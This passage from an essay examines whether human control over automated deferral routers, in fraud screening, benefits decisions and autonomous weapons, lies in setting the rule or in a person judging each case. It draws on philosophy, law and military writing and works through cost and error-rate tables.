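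The obvious candidates are the people who can change the setting now. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which a subordinate goes ahead without asking and the principal can stop him later. She does so only if letting him continue would hurt her more than stopping him would. She keeps her authority in the meantime, and when she reviews a project and lets it continue, she has made a choice. By the same reasoning, a successor who reviews the threshold and leaves it at 0.80 has chosen 0.80 as much as the person who first set it. A successor who doesn't know the threshold exists hasn't decided anything, though we may blame him for not knowing.

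Zouridis and colleagues point out that software engineers and data analysts in government formally work under the powers of ministers and senior managers, who have to approve a new application or a new link between systems before anyone can use it. In practice, the developers often steer the managers. At the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers works in a separate building, thinks up improvements and periodically presents them to the management. The group has no formal decision-making power, but according to Zouridis and colleagues it steers much of the agency's software development. A manager who can only accept or refuse what the developers bring is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

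The child benefit and income tax systems they studied raise a more serious difficulty. Both had grown over many years as new parts were added to old ones, and even computer experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process. A minister may have the right to change such a rule but be unable to because nobody can find it.

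## The view that control over the rule is control over the cases

The second view concerns a minister or manager who can find the rule in her computer system, knows how it behaves, can change it tomorrow and expects the blame if it goes wrong. On this view, she controls the outcomes of all the cases, including the ones nobody looks at. She would not control them if she could not find the rule. The view does not require that she decided about people she has never heard of, only that their cases came out as they did under her control.

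People who hold this view start from ordinary government. When a parliament sets a fixed fine for speeding, it decides the cases of drivers its members will never meet. We call those fines the parliament's doing, and nobody thinks the law is out of human control just because no legislator is present when a driver is fined. Military writers argue similarly. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* points out that a commander ultimately decides whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular operation. A writer for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, who drafted early briefing papers on meaningful human control, takes human control to include all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

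### Doing the thinking beforehand

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) gives an economic account of when it makes sense to settle cases in advance. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. "Drive no faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, but standards cost more to apply because each driver, and later each judge, has to work out what "reasonable" means.

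Suppose that building and testing a predictor and router costs a merchant £200,000, and that running them costs 10p a purchase. Telling analysts to decline anything suspicious costs nothing to write down but £4 a purchase to apply. The learned rule becomes cheaper after

$$\frac{200{,}000}{4.00-0.10}\approx 51{,}300$$

purchases, which a merchant with 10,000 purchases a day reaches in just over five days. Cheapness is not control, but the same arithmetic explains why the careful thinking tends to go into the rule. No company can spend a month on one £30 purchase, and it can easily spend six months on a rule that will handle millions of them. (Spread over a year's purchases, the £200,000 comes to about 5p each.)

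Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. This distinction helps the view against the frequent objection that rules are crude, since a router can use hundreds of facts about a purchase and still be fixed before the purchase arrives.

Two features of a learned router fit Kaplow's account less well. First, one advantage of rules is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them. Customers cannot look up a router's threshold, and a merchant has good reason to hide it from fraudsters. Second, a legislator writes the content of a rule, but a router's owner chooses data and a training method, and these produce the content. The router does not change when a new purchase arrives, but the owner may only then find out how it treats purchases of that kind.

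### The legislator and the judge

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the philosopher John Rawls (1955) offers a different reason for separating rules from cases. He imagines a son who asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court found him guilty. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. The first answer justifies an act within a practice by what J did, while the second justifies the practice itself by its future effects. Rawls assigns the first kind of argument to the judge and the second to the legislator.

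A merchant can answer a customer's complaint in the same two ways. If the customer asks why no analyst looked at the purchase, the merchant can say that it scored 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95. If the customer asks why there is a threshold, the merchant can say that the analysts have time for one purchase in twenty, and this is where they prevent the most errors. A defender of the view will say that if the second answer is good, the owner doesn't need to justify how each purchase was handled.

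Rawls's distinction also explains what goes wrong when an owner moves the line by one place to help a friend. She holds the legislator's office but is acting on a single case. Rawls considers an institution he calls "telishment", in which officials may secretly frame an innocent man when they believe society will benefit. Its defenders have to justify the whole institution, including the risk that officials will abuse their power and the public's uncertainty about who is guilty. A router that allows private adjustments is likewise a different institution from one that does not, and the merchant's second answer does not justify allowing them.

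The analogy with legislation is weaker than it appears. Rawls's definition of punishment includes a trial, so the legislator settles what follows from guilt, but a court determines whether a particular person is guilty. A machine that declines a purchase as fraudulent does both steps, since it classifies the purchase as fraud and then declines it.

A further problem arises in Rawls's account of rules. On what he calls the practice conception, rules define an activity, as the rules of baseball define a strikeout. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has misunderstood the game. On the summary conception, a rule is a guide that people adopt because it gives the right answer in a large enough share of cases. Anyone may reconsider such a guide, and in extraordinary cases they should set it aside and judge the case on its merits.

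A threshold is a guide of this second sort. Whether a purchase is fraudulent doesn't depend on what the router does with it, and the owner picked 0.95 by estimating how often the machine would be right. So the merchant can't end the argument by citing the threshold, as an umpire can by citing the rule about strikes. The customer may reply that her case was extraordinary. The merchant then needs a way to notice extraordinary cases, which the router is supposed to provide.

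### Treating like cases alike

Defenders of the view can also argue from fairness. In the earlier batch of 10,000 cases, reviewers were wrong on 8% of the middle band. If their errors are independent and equally likely on every case, two identical cases in that band will get different answers with probability

$$2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08 \approx 0.15,$$

or about one pair in seven. A trained predictor normally gives both the same answer. Somebody can also examine one rule before it applies to anyone, which nobody can do with the moods of forty hurried reviewers.

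But the machine was wrong on 10% of the same band, so the owner gains consistency and loses a little accuracy. The machine may also refuse the same honest customer every time she shops if her habits resemble fraud. With reviewers who err at random, her chance of three wrongful refusals in a row would be about one in two thousand.

A router brings back some of the inconsistency that the machine removes. If two nearly identical purchases score 0.949 and 0.951, an analyst decides one and the machine decides the other. If the owner resets the threshold each day at the five-hundredth purchase, the same purchase can go to a person on a quiet Tuesday and to the machine on a busy Saturday. The fairness argument therefore favours a fixed threshold, and it depends on someone having examined which purchases the rule treats as alike.

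### Tracking

An owner cannot tell from any of this how much control over the rule is enough. The best-known answer comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will and responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone on a potent drug causes his actions but lacks this control if a good reason to stop would not stop him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two conditions it must meet to be under meaningful human control.

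The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. Getting the right answer is not enough, because the system would also have to behave differently if the relevant facts were different. Their example is a program that classifies photographs of wolves and huskies perfectly until it fails on a husky in the snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the program was responding to the background.

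To apply tracking to a router, the owner must first decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers to count as well as those of operators, which is why their account fits the view. For the merchant, the relevant reasons could include its own wish to stop fraud and its customers' wish not to have honest purchases refused.

Next, the owner lists the facts that those reasons make relevant, such as the price, signs of a stolen card and what a refusal would do to the customer. She can then take purchases that the router left with the machine, change one relevant fact at a time, and see whether they now go to an analyst. She also changes facts that should not matter, such as the customer's browser, and checks that the purchase takes the same route as before. If it doesn't, the router is relying on an irrelevant fact.

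Finally, she asks what would happen if the reasons changed. If the merchant comes to think that refusing honest customers is worse than it had supposed, it can adjust a router with a separate threshold the same afternoon, but a router that needs retraining will keep sorting cases by the old reasons until it is retrained.

How responsive a system must be depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a service robot in healthcare to respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop, but they give no figure. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work on turning tracking into design requirements for cars that can switch between human and automated driving.

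Tracking also doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies the condition, because the weapon does what she wants. By the same standard, a merchant who designs a router to keep embarrassing complaints away from staff has the router under control.

### When the machine is sure and the case is grave

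The most common kind of router fails the tracking test because it relies on a confidence score, which reflects the machine's uncertainty but not how bad an error would be. Suppose a £20 shirt and a replacement part for a home dialysis machine both score 0.97. If only purchases scoring below 0.95 go to an analyst, an analyst sees neither. Even if the part cost £20,000 or the patient needed it more urgently, it would not go to an analyst unless the machine's confidence also fell below 0.95.

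The usual repair is to let the cost of an error vary from case to case. Let $p$ be the machine's confidence, $K$ the cost of an error in this case, $h$ the reviewer's chance of error and $r$ the cost of the reviewer's time. The router should defer when the machine's expected cost is higher than the reviewer's:

$$(1-p)K > hK + r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1-h-\frac{r}{K}.$$

The table gives the resulting thresholds for two invented reviewers, one who never errs and whose time costs 0.05, and one who errs 2% of the time and whose time costs 0.03.

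| Cost of an error ($K$) | Threshold with a perfect reviewer | Threshold with a reviewer who errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.9797 |

The repair works to some extent. If a wrong answer about the dialysis part is ten times as bad as an ordinary error, the part now goes to an analyst in either column, and the shirt still doesn't.

In the last column, though, the threshold never rises above 0.98, no matter how much is at stake. A purchase that scores 0.99 stays with the machine even if an error would kill someone. This is correct if the aim is to avoid errors, because the reviewer would make twice as many. The limit rises if reviewers take more care over grave cases. If they don't, anyone who wants a person to judge the purchase must have a reason other than accuracy.

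Stakes-weighting also requires more of the owner than a single threshold does, because she has to put a number on each kind of harm. The merchant's number may include refunds and bank charges but omit the harm to a patient whose order is refused. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on tracking as a condition and still disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Here, that becomes a disagreement about the value of $K$.

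High thresholds are hard to check as well. The machine should misjudge one in 200 purchases scored at 0.995. If the merchant sees 100 grave purchases a year near that score, it should expect one error every two years, so it will need a long time to learn whether the scores are too high. And if the number of analysts is fixed, each grave purchase they review leaves one more ordinary purchase for the machine to decide.

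The hardest problem is that somebody has to recognise the stakes before anyone has looked at the case. The price of an order is in the data, but the fact that a customer is flying abroad tomorrow and needs the part tonight probably isn't, and a second model that guesses at such things can repeat the husky mistake. An owner can avoid some of the guessing by sending every order for medical equipment to a person, whatever its score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Both measures work for dangers that somebody foresaw. Weighting errors by their stakes can therefore bring a router much closer to satisfying the tracking condition, but only for stakes that the owner has thought of and the system can detect.

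### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, concerns the people who design and use the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems with many designers and users. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects.

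An organisation can fail this condition even though everyone in it means well. For example, a data scientist might know that the router's scores are unreliable for new customers but assume that deciding how to use the router is the manager's responsibility. The manager might accept that responsibility but believe that a score of 0.95 means 95%. Neither of them both understands the system and answers for it, so neither meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

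Making the manager sign off on the router does not ensure that the manager controls which cases people see. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that autonomous weapons can remain under control without an operator involved in the attack, provided that commanders follow an appropriate procedure, such as NATO's, when deploying them. The philosopher Peter Asaro insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since they see no need for the controlling person to be near the effect. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge the software's robustness, its likely behaviour in that particular place and the training of its operators, among other things, and requiring commanders to understand all this does not ensure that they do.

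They also give people who use such a system a duty to check that it lets them do what they ought to do, and its designers a duty to make the check possible. For a router, this might mean letting analysts regularly open a random sample of the purchases the machine kept. Otherwise, the analysts are responsible for catching fraud in their queue but cannot see which purchases were left out of it.

### Control spread over a process

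If no single person understands everything, perhaps the organisation as a whole can be in control. Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, makes this case in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that draws on research with more than 50 practitioners. Ekelhof follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended weapon and an aim point. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already approved the target.

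The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. A computer suggests when to release it, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb down. The pilot will probably never see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful. Anyone who looks for meaningful control only in the cockpit may conclude that an ordinary crewed aircraft lacks it. Ekelhof argues that control is distributed over many people at different stages, and that we should ask how the military organisation ensures it.

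Ekelhof's example supports the view that control need not lie with the last person to touch a case. It gives less support to the claim that nobody needs to look at the case at all, because several people examined this particular compound before the pilot took off and so exercised control over that case. The example would match a purchase that goes through without review only if the staff had approved a general description of compounds and left the aircraft to find one.

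### Accepting by default

A recent proposal about expert advice comes closer to the way a router divides work. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when a person should accept the output of a system more reliable than human experts. (Philosophers call this deferring to the machine, the reverse of deferral as used here.) One answer is that the output should replace the person's own reasons, because mixing in a less reliable judgment tends to make the result worse. Lange rejects this answer, partly because a machine's good track record can lead people to believe that its output reflects facts it was never given.

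The person should accept the system's output by default unless the question lies outside the domain for which people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or machine disagrees, or the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. A human arbiter deals with these exceptions.

A router could detect some of these exceptions. It can flag purchases unlike its training data, monitoring can reveal recurring errors, and a second model can supply a second opinion. The fourth exception is harder to detect because it depends on information that the system doesn't have. An analyst who has just spoken to the customer may have that information, but a router that receives only the machine's data cannot detect that it exists. The merchant needs another way to learn of it, such as a phone number that customers can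 call.

Lange also assumes that somebody receives each output and can notice problems with it. At 93% coverage, nobody receives most of the outputs. An owner who applies the account to a router has to replace that person's alertness with tests, monitoring and appeals. Lange adds that few current systems would meet the conditions for default acceptance, though narrow, clinically validated medical imaging systems that leave clinicians room to question odd results come close.

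### What the router owner must be able to do

The view therefore holds only for router owners who can foresee how the router will behave, understand why, revise it and answer for it.

Foresight means that before launch the owner of a learned router can say roughly how many cases people will see, what kinds they will be, and how often the machine will be wrong on the rest. She does not have to say whose cases they will be. A parliament that passes a speeding fine has this foresight. Whether the router's owner can do as well is an empirical question.

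People can forecast a rule's results accurately without understanding how it works. Someone who tested the wolf program on more pictures from the same collection would have predicted its error rate correctly, but would have been baffled when it mislabeled a husky in the snow. An owner who knows which facts determine the router's decisions can tell when last year's test results no longer predict how it will handle this year's cases.

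Revising a rule takes power as well as knowledge. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count retraining and redesign as forms of human intervention, alongside correcting a single output. They say that a person can intervene only if she recognises that something needs doing and has enough control to do it. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which often relies on data gathered over days or weeks and prevents future harm. A merchant that handles 10,000 purchases a day with 93% coverage, and checks its router weekly, lets the machine decide about 65,000 purchases between checks. The merchant can apologise for a wrongful refusal and take the order again. When an outcome can't be undone, revising the rule doesn't help the people whose cases have already gone wrong, so the owner needs better foresight.

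Answering for the router means that those people can find someone who must explain what happened and fix what can still be fixed. This condition is the easiest to meet on paper, since any organisation can write a name on a form. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. A team may share the conditions among its members, as it shares control in Ekelhof's example, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account at least one member must both understand the router and know that she will answer for it. She also needs either the power to change its settings or someone with that power who will listen to her.

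## The view that control requires a person's judgment on each case

On the third view, a case is under human control only if a person considers it before the outcome takes effect. A router's owner can foresee what it will do, understand it, revise it and answer for it, and still not know that one customer is flying abroad tomorrow and needs a dialysis part tonight. Nobody has considered that customer's purchase individually, although the people who set the router thought about purchases of a certain kind. Defenders of this view argue from the limits of general rules and, in the debate about weapons, from what we owe people before we kill them.

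### Facts that nobody put on the list

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. This is the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses two appointments without notice. One claimant missed both because she was sitting with her son in intensive care. The office can add hospital visits to its list of excuses, but the next claimant may miss appointments because his house flooded, and each amendment comes after the rule has gone wrong for somebody. Any rule uses a limited list of facts. Sooner or later, a fact missing from the list will change the right answer without changing the rule's answer. So the case has to be looked at by somebody who can notice that fact and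 see why it matters.

Requiring a person's judgment on each case is different from requiring consistency. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes individualised justice as a possible motive for wanting systems to treat similar people similarly, but a system can do that without considering anyone individually. The mother is complaining that the benefits office treated her exactly as it treats everyone else who misses two appointments.

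People can also notice a fact the rule doesn't list and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The Dutch official was judging an individual case when he or she saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education, but the car may have been borrowed. Binns describes reconciling individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination as a challenge for any system that includes human reviewers.

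The argument is also weaker against some newer machines than against a model with forty input columns. A language model that reads the mother's letter can pick out the intensive care unit even if no designer thought of it. This seems not to be enough under Binns's definition, because such a model generalises from its training data. But experienced officials have also learned from earlier cases, so a defender of the view has to explain why relying on that experience isn't generalisation too.

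A router may leave many of the cases that need a person's judgment with the machine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases depend on an unlisted fact that is unrelated to the machine's confidence. A router that defers 7% of cases will send about seven of the 100 to a person and leave 93 with the machine. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise the seven to 14. The router can do better only if the unlisted fact is correlated with something in the data, and often it won't be.

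Binns also warns that applying human judgment unevenly may create inequities in individual justice. If a model has seen many claimants from cities and few from villages, it will probably be less confident about the villagers, and the router will send a larger share of them to a person. A reviewer is then more likely to learn about a villager's hospital visit than a city dweller's. Under the budget rule, a claimant's chance of human attention depends on how much reviewers have helped with cases like hers, so a generalisation determines who gets individual justice.

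### Judgment before lethal force

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Peter Asaro (2012) argues for a stricter requirement, but only for the use of lethal force. He holds that before each use, a person who knows the relevant facts must have thought about the lives at stake and decided to take them.

Part of the argument resembles the one about unlisted facts. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Both tasks take interpretation. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Applying this test to a man on a roof with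 a telephone takes some understanding of tactics, local customs and his intentions.

Asaro wrote that no computer system known at the time could weigh contradictory legal perspectives and draw insight from them. That claim looks less secure now that language models can generate arguments for both sides of a case, but his main argument does not depend on it. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to. He argues that even a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers should only advise them, because the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake. On his view, a commander may delegate that duty to another responsible person, if she oversees them, but not to a machine, because a machine cannot bear responsibility.

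The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) similarly ties the need for human agency to moral responsibility, which people cannot transfer to a computer, and to dignity, because it matters how people die as well as whether they do. Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce their targets to data points. This objection also applies to some human decisions, since an officer who approves a strike from a list of coordinates may see only data points too. Greater machine accuracy does not weaken any of these reasons. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* points out that such arguments support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control.

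Even so, neither Asaro nor the ICRC requires a separate judgment about each person. Asaro asks for a decision in each use of force, and the ICRC asks for a close enough connection between the user's intent and the consequences "in a specific attack". Ekelhof's pilot could pass this test, although the people who approved the compound as a target may not have known who was inside. It is harder to decide how much one attack can include. Heyns (2017) describes autonomous weapons whose on-board computers determine whom to attack and when, while people remain in the "wider" decision-making loop. If a single order could send such a weapon to search a province for targets for a month, calling the whole month one attack would make the requirement meaningless. The ICRC therefore also suggests limits on how long a weapon operates, where it can go and what it may target.

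If a router sent only uncertain targets to an officer, the machine would attack the rest without any human judgment. Asaro would forbid this however accurate the machine was, so coverage, the share of cases the machine decides alone, has to be zero for decisions to attack. The principle does not require a person to review decisions not to attack. Asaro suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about arrest, deportation, eviction and healthcare, but they would be hard to extend to a declined order for a £20 shirt.

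### Why the strict view forbids triage

Taken strictly, the view that a person must judge every case rules out using a router, which is useful because it leaves most cases to a machine and spares people from looking at them. A hospital triage nurse, by contrast, sees each patient before deciding who can wait.

At five minutes a case, reviewing 10,000 purchases takes 833 hours, or about 119 people working seven hours each. Reviewing 500 takes six people. Those six could instead spend 15 seconds on each of the 10,000, which would technically meet the requirement but leave them no time to notice an unusual fact. Requiring a person's judgment on each case would also rule out speed cameras and spam filters, which most people accept.

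One response is to let anyone who objects to a decision ask for a person to review it. Appeals cost little if few people use them, and they can bring out facts the router never received. But an appeal usually comes after the decision has taken effect, so it is a correction rather than a form of control. The benefits office could avoid this by continuing payments until a person had heard the appeal, but that would still depend on the mother in the intensive care unit opening her post.

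Defenders therefore have to specify which cases require a person. The law offers limited help so far. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) writes that European law has embraced such a right and American law is moving in the same direction, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

### A person for every refusal

Asaro's principle restricts attacking but not holding fire. The same asymmetry suggests a compromise for ordinary decisions, in which the machine may grant a request or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. This rule concentrates human attention on the people with the most to lose.

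*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a version of this view to humanitarian aid. It describes a model that ranks households when there is not enough aid for everyone. The model may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak's version is stricter about grants, since a person judges the cases in the queue and the model only ranks them. Nobody has yet trained the model on real data, so the rule is a design principle that has not been used in practice.

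The looser version, with automatic grants, is easier to cost. Suppose that the machine proposes to refuse 90% of the cases that deserve refusal and, by mistake, 5% of those that deserve a grant. It grants everything else immediately. If a share $a$ of 10,000 cases deserves refusal, the number of reviews is

$$10{,}000\,\big[0.90\,a+0.05\,(1-a)\big].$$

Each review takes 15 minutes, and the reviewers, for the sake of the example, are always right.

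| Cases that deserve refusal | Reviews | Hours of review | Wrongful refusals prevented | Wrongful grants nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 925 | 231 | 475 | 50 |
| 20% | 2,200 | 550 | 400 | 200 |
| 60% | 5,600 | 1,400 | 200 | 600 |

At a refusal rate of 5%, about half the people in the queue deserve a grant, so it takes roughly two reviews to prevent one wrongful refusal. At 60%, it takes 28, and the office needs 200 people working seven hours each to review the batch. A merchant who declines few purchases can probably afford enough reviewers, but a housing department that turns most applicants away may not be able to, even though its refusals do far more damage.

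An office that cannot afford the reviews can hire more people, let the machine grant more doubtful requests, or let the queue grow. Granting more requests may be sensible. If a wrongful grant costs £30 and a review costs £4, granting without review is cheaper whenever the chance that the case deserves refusal is below 4/30, or about 13%. This is generous to applicants, but whether it is fair to everyone else depends on who pays for the wrongful grants.

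Grants often harm someone, although the rule is based on the assumption that they don't. Approving a fraudster's purchase harms the person whose card he stole. A lender can ruin a borrower by granting her a loan she can't repay. The last column of the table shows the number of cases like these, and nobody looks at any of them under the one-sided rule. An owner could extend the rule to decisions that are adverse to anyone, but then most cases would need a person again. If she extends it only to dangers she can foresee, such as firearms licences, she is relying on a list again. The same problem arises with weapons when holding fire can also lead to deaths, and Asaro mentions anti-missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty would have to consider.

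People can also lose because of their place in the queue. Nowak reports that humanitarian appeals in 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested, or about a quarter. Suppose an agency has enough money to help 2,500 of 10,000 eligible households, and its staff work down the machine's ranking, approving each household they review until the money runs out. The other 7,500 households get nothing, and no person has considered them, although the machine didn't reject any of them.

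Nowak cites Novissi, a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to rank households and tried to reach the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to help. Forbidding automatic rejections would not have helped a poor household ranked too low for the budget to cover. Human administration does not reliably prevent such errors either. Nowak also cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes, all of which missed at least 44% of eligible households.

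The agency could treat running out of money as a refusal and require a person to examine every household before committing the budget, which would restore the full 10,000 reviews. With far fewer reviews, it could instead add 250 for households drawn at random from the lower 7,500 and hold back some aid for those the ranking had placed too low. Each of the 7,500 would then have a one-in-thirty chance of review by a person. In Nowak's design, people also set the weights that produce the ranking, and for most households at the bottom, this control over the rule is the only human control.

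### Whether reviewers can do the job

All of these calculations assume competent reviewers. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, which nobody has properly examined. He concludes from the available evidence that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it lends legitimacy to flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame for the harm those algorithms do.

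The one-sided rule is vulnerable to both criticisms. If 20 reviewers have one seven-hour day to finish the 5,600 refusals in the table, each case gets 90 seconds. Since 96% of the proposed refusals are correct, reviewers who accept every one will look reliable while failing all 200 people who should not have been refused. The office can then truthfully say that a person made every refusal. An applicant may find such a decision harder to challenge than one that the office openly attributes to a machine. In remarks summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green made the same point about the people overseeing Gmail account bans, who have tight schedules and many cases.

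Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. This resembles rule-level control, except that the router owner no longer judges her own router. Green's scheme also keeps some decisions entirely for people, so he does not oppose all case-level control. He objects to adding a person to an automated process and assuming that she will catch its mistakes.

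Defenders of case-level control have a good reply, which is that Green's evidence shows many oversight arrangements are bad but leaves open whether good ones are possible. Asaro had presented much of this argument ten years earlier. He considers a human decision-maker necessary but not sufficient. That person also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and enough information, and must be accountable for the decision. Asaro writes that someone who approves targets from a scrolling list "may be no better than an automaton", and he considers it irresponsible to design such a job. He argues that we shouldn't lower our standards just because we can degrade human judgment to the level of a machine's.

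Defenders of this reply should say in advance what working conditions would be good enough, because otherwise they can blame every failure on poor conditions. They should then test reviewers under those conditions, for example by adding refusals known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If well-trained people with 15 minutes a case still miss most of them, the reply fails for that kind of decision. If reviewers need an hour, the reply holds, but the cost in the table's third column quadruples.

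Institutional oversight cannot replace the person who notices the intensive care unit. A public review can approve the rule about missed appointments, and even its known error rate, without examining the mother's case. The two safeguards are fairly compatible. A defender of case-level control can accept Green's demand for evidence, and an agency that cannot show that its reviewers notice such circumstances would have to stop presenting their signatures as a protection.

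Asaro and Green still differ over what a machine's good record could justify. Under Green's scheme, evidence and public approval could justify letting a machine take over a decision that is not reserved for people. Asaro holds that when a state determines someone's human rights, a machine cannot acceptably replace the person who decides, however well it performs. If so, a state without enough competent reviewers would have to make fewer of those decisions.

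## Can the people who set a router know what it will do?

The view that controlling the rule means controlling the cases holds only if a router's owners can predict its effects. Green's institutional oversight also depends on such predictions, since the public can't usefully approve a router whose effects nobody can predict. Owners base their predictions on records of past cases, and those records have gaps.

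### What the training data leave out

The first gap, which Leitão and colleagues complained of, is in the training data. Learning to defer needs a human answer for every training case, but merchants have answers only for the purchases that an earlier router sent to an analyst. A developer can fill the gap by modelling how analysts decided the purchases they saw and applying the model to the rest. Mozannar and Sontag suggested a scheme of this kind. Leitão and colleagues object that it fails when the two sets of purchases differ, as they will if a router chose between them. Suppose analysts have mostly seen overseas orders, on which they are right 90% of the time. They have never reviewed a gift card, because gift cards have always scored high. The machine is right about 94% of gift cards, but analysts would be right about 98%, because they would ring the customer. A developer who assumes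 that analysts are right 90% of the time on everything will train a router that leaves every gift card with the machine. The merchant then collects no human answers about gift cards, so the next router is trained with the same mistake. For this reason, Leitão and colleagues conclude that learning to defer cannot be used to improve an existing deferral system, or be updated later from the system's own records.

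Some outcomes are missing too. A merchant finds out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it let the purchase through, just as a lender finds out whether someone would repay only by lending to her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can reverse the result of a comparison between machine and analyst.

Suppose the machine has declined the last 1,000 orders shipped to one warehouse, and 200 of them came from honest customers. The developer cannot tell which ones, and records all 1,000 as fraud. Analysts would have approved 150 of the honest orders and, by mistake, 20 of the fraudulent ones.

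| | True errors | Errors according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 200 (20%) | 0 |
| Analysts | 70 (7%) | 170 (17%) |

The router keeps these orders with the machine because the recorded outcomes treat every honest customer whom an analyst would have approved as an analyst's mistake. If it had the true outcomes, it would send the orders to analysts. The merchant could get the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of such orders, if it is willing to pay for the fraud.

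Some fields hardly have this problem. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) studied patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratory tests show how an infection responds to several antibiotics, including those the doctor didn't prescribe, whereas no laboratory test can show how a declined purchase would have turned out. The results take days and the doctor has to prescribe at once, but a developer working with old records can see how each alternative would have turned out. The researchers could therefore estimate how often each candidate policy would choose an effective drug, and how often it would use broad-spectrum antibiotics, whose overuse makes infections more resistant across the population. A hospital choosing among such policies can predict well how each will perform across its patients as a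 group, although it still has to wait for the laboratory to learn whether the next patient got the right drug.

Even complete records show only how reviewers performed before the router was introduced. Leitão and colleagues note that reviewers learn and revise their beliefs, and that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection. If analysts become much better at spotting stolen cards, a router that relies on last year's estimates will keep leaving those purchases to the machine. Analysts may also become worse at routine purchases they no longer see, so the router will overrate them if it ever sends such purchases back.

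### What an average hides

Even if an owner filled all these gaps and knew her router's exact error rate, she might not know who bears the errors. The table below uses invented figures for a benefits office with two groups of claimants. The router defers the 400 cases on which the machine is least confident.

| | City claimants | Village claimants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
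| Errors if the machine decides everything | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 250 (12.5%) |
| Cases deferred | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Errors on the cases the machine keeps | 10 of 900 (1.1%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 150 of 1,600 (9.4%) |

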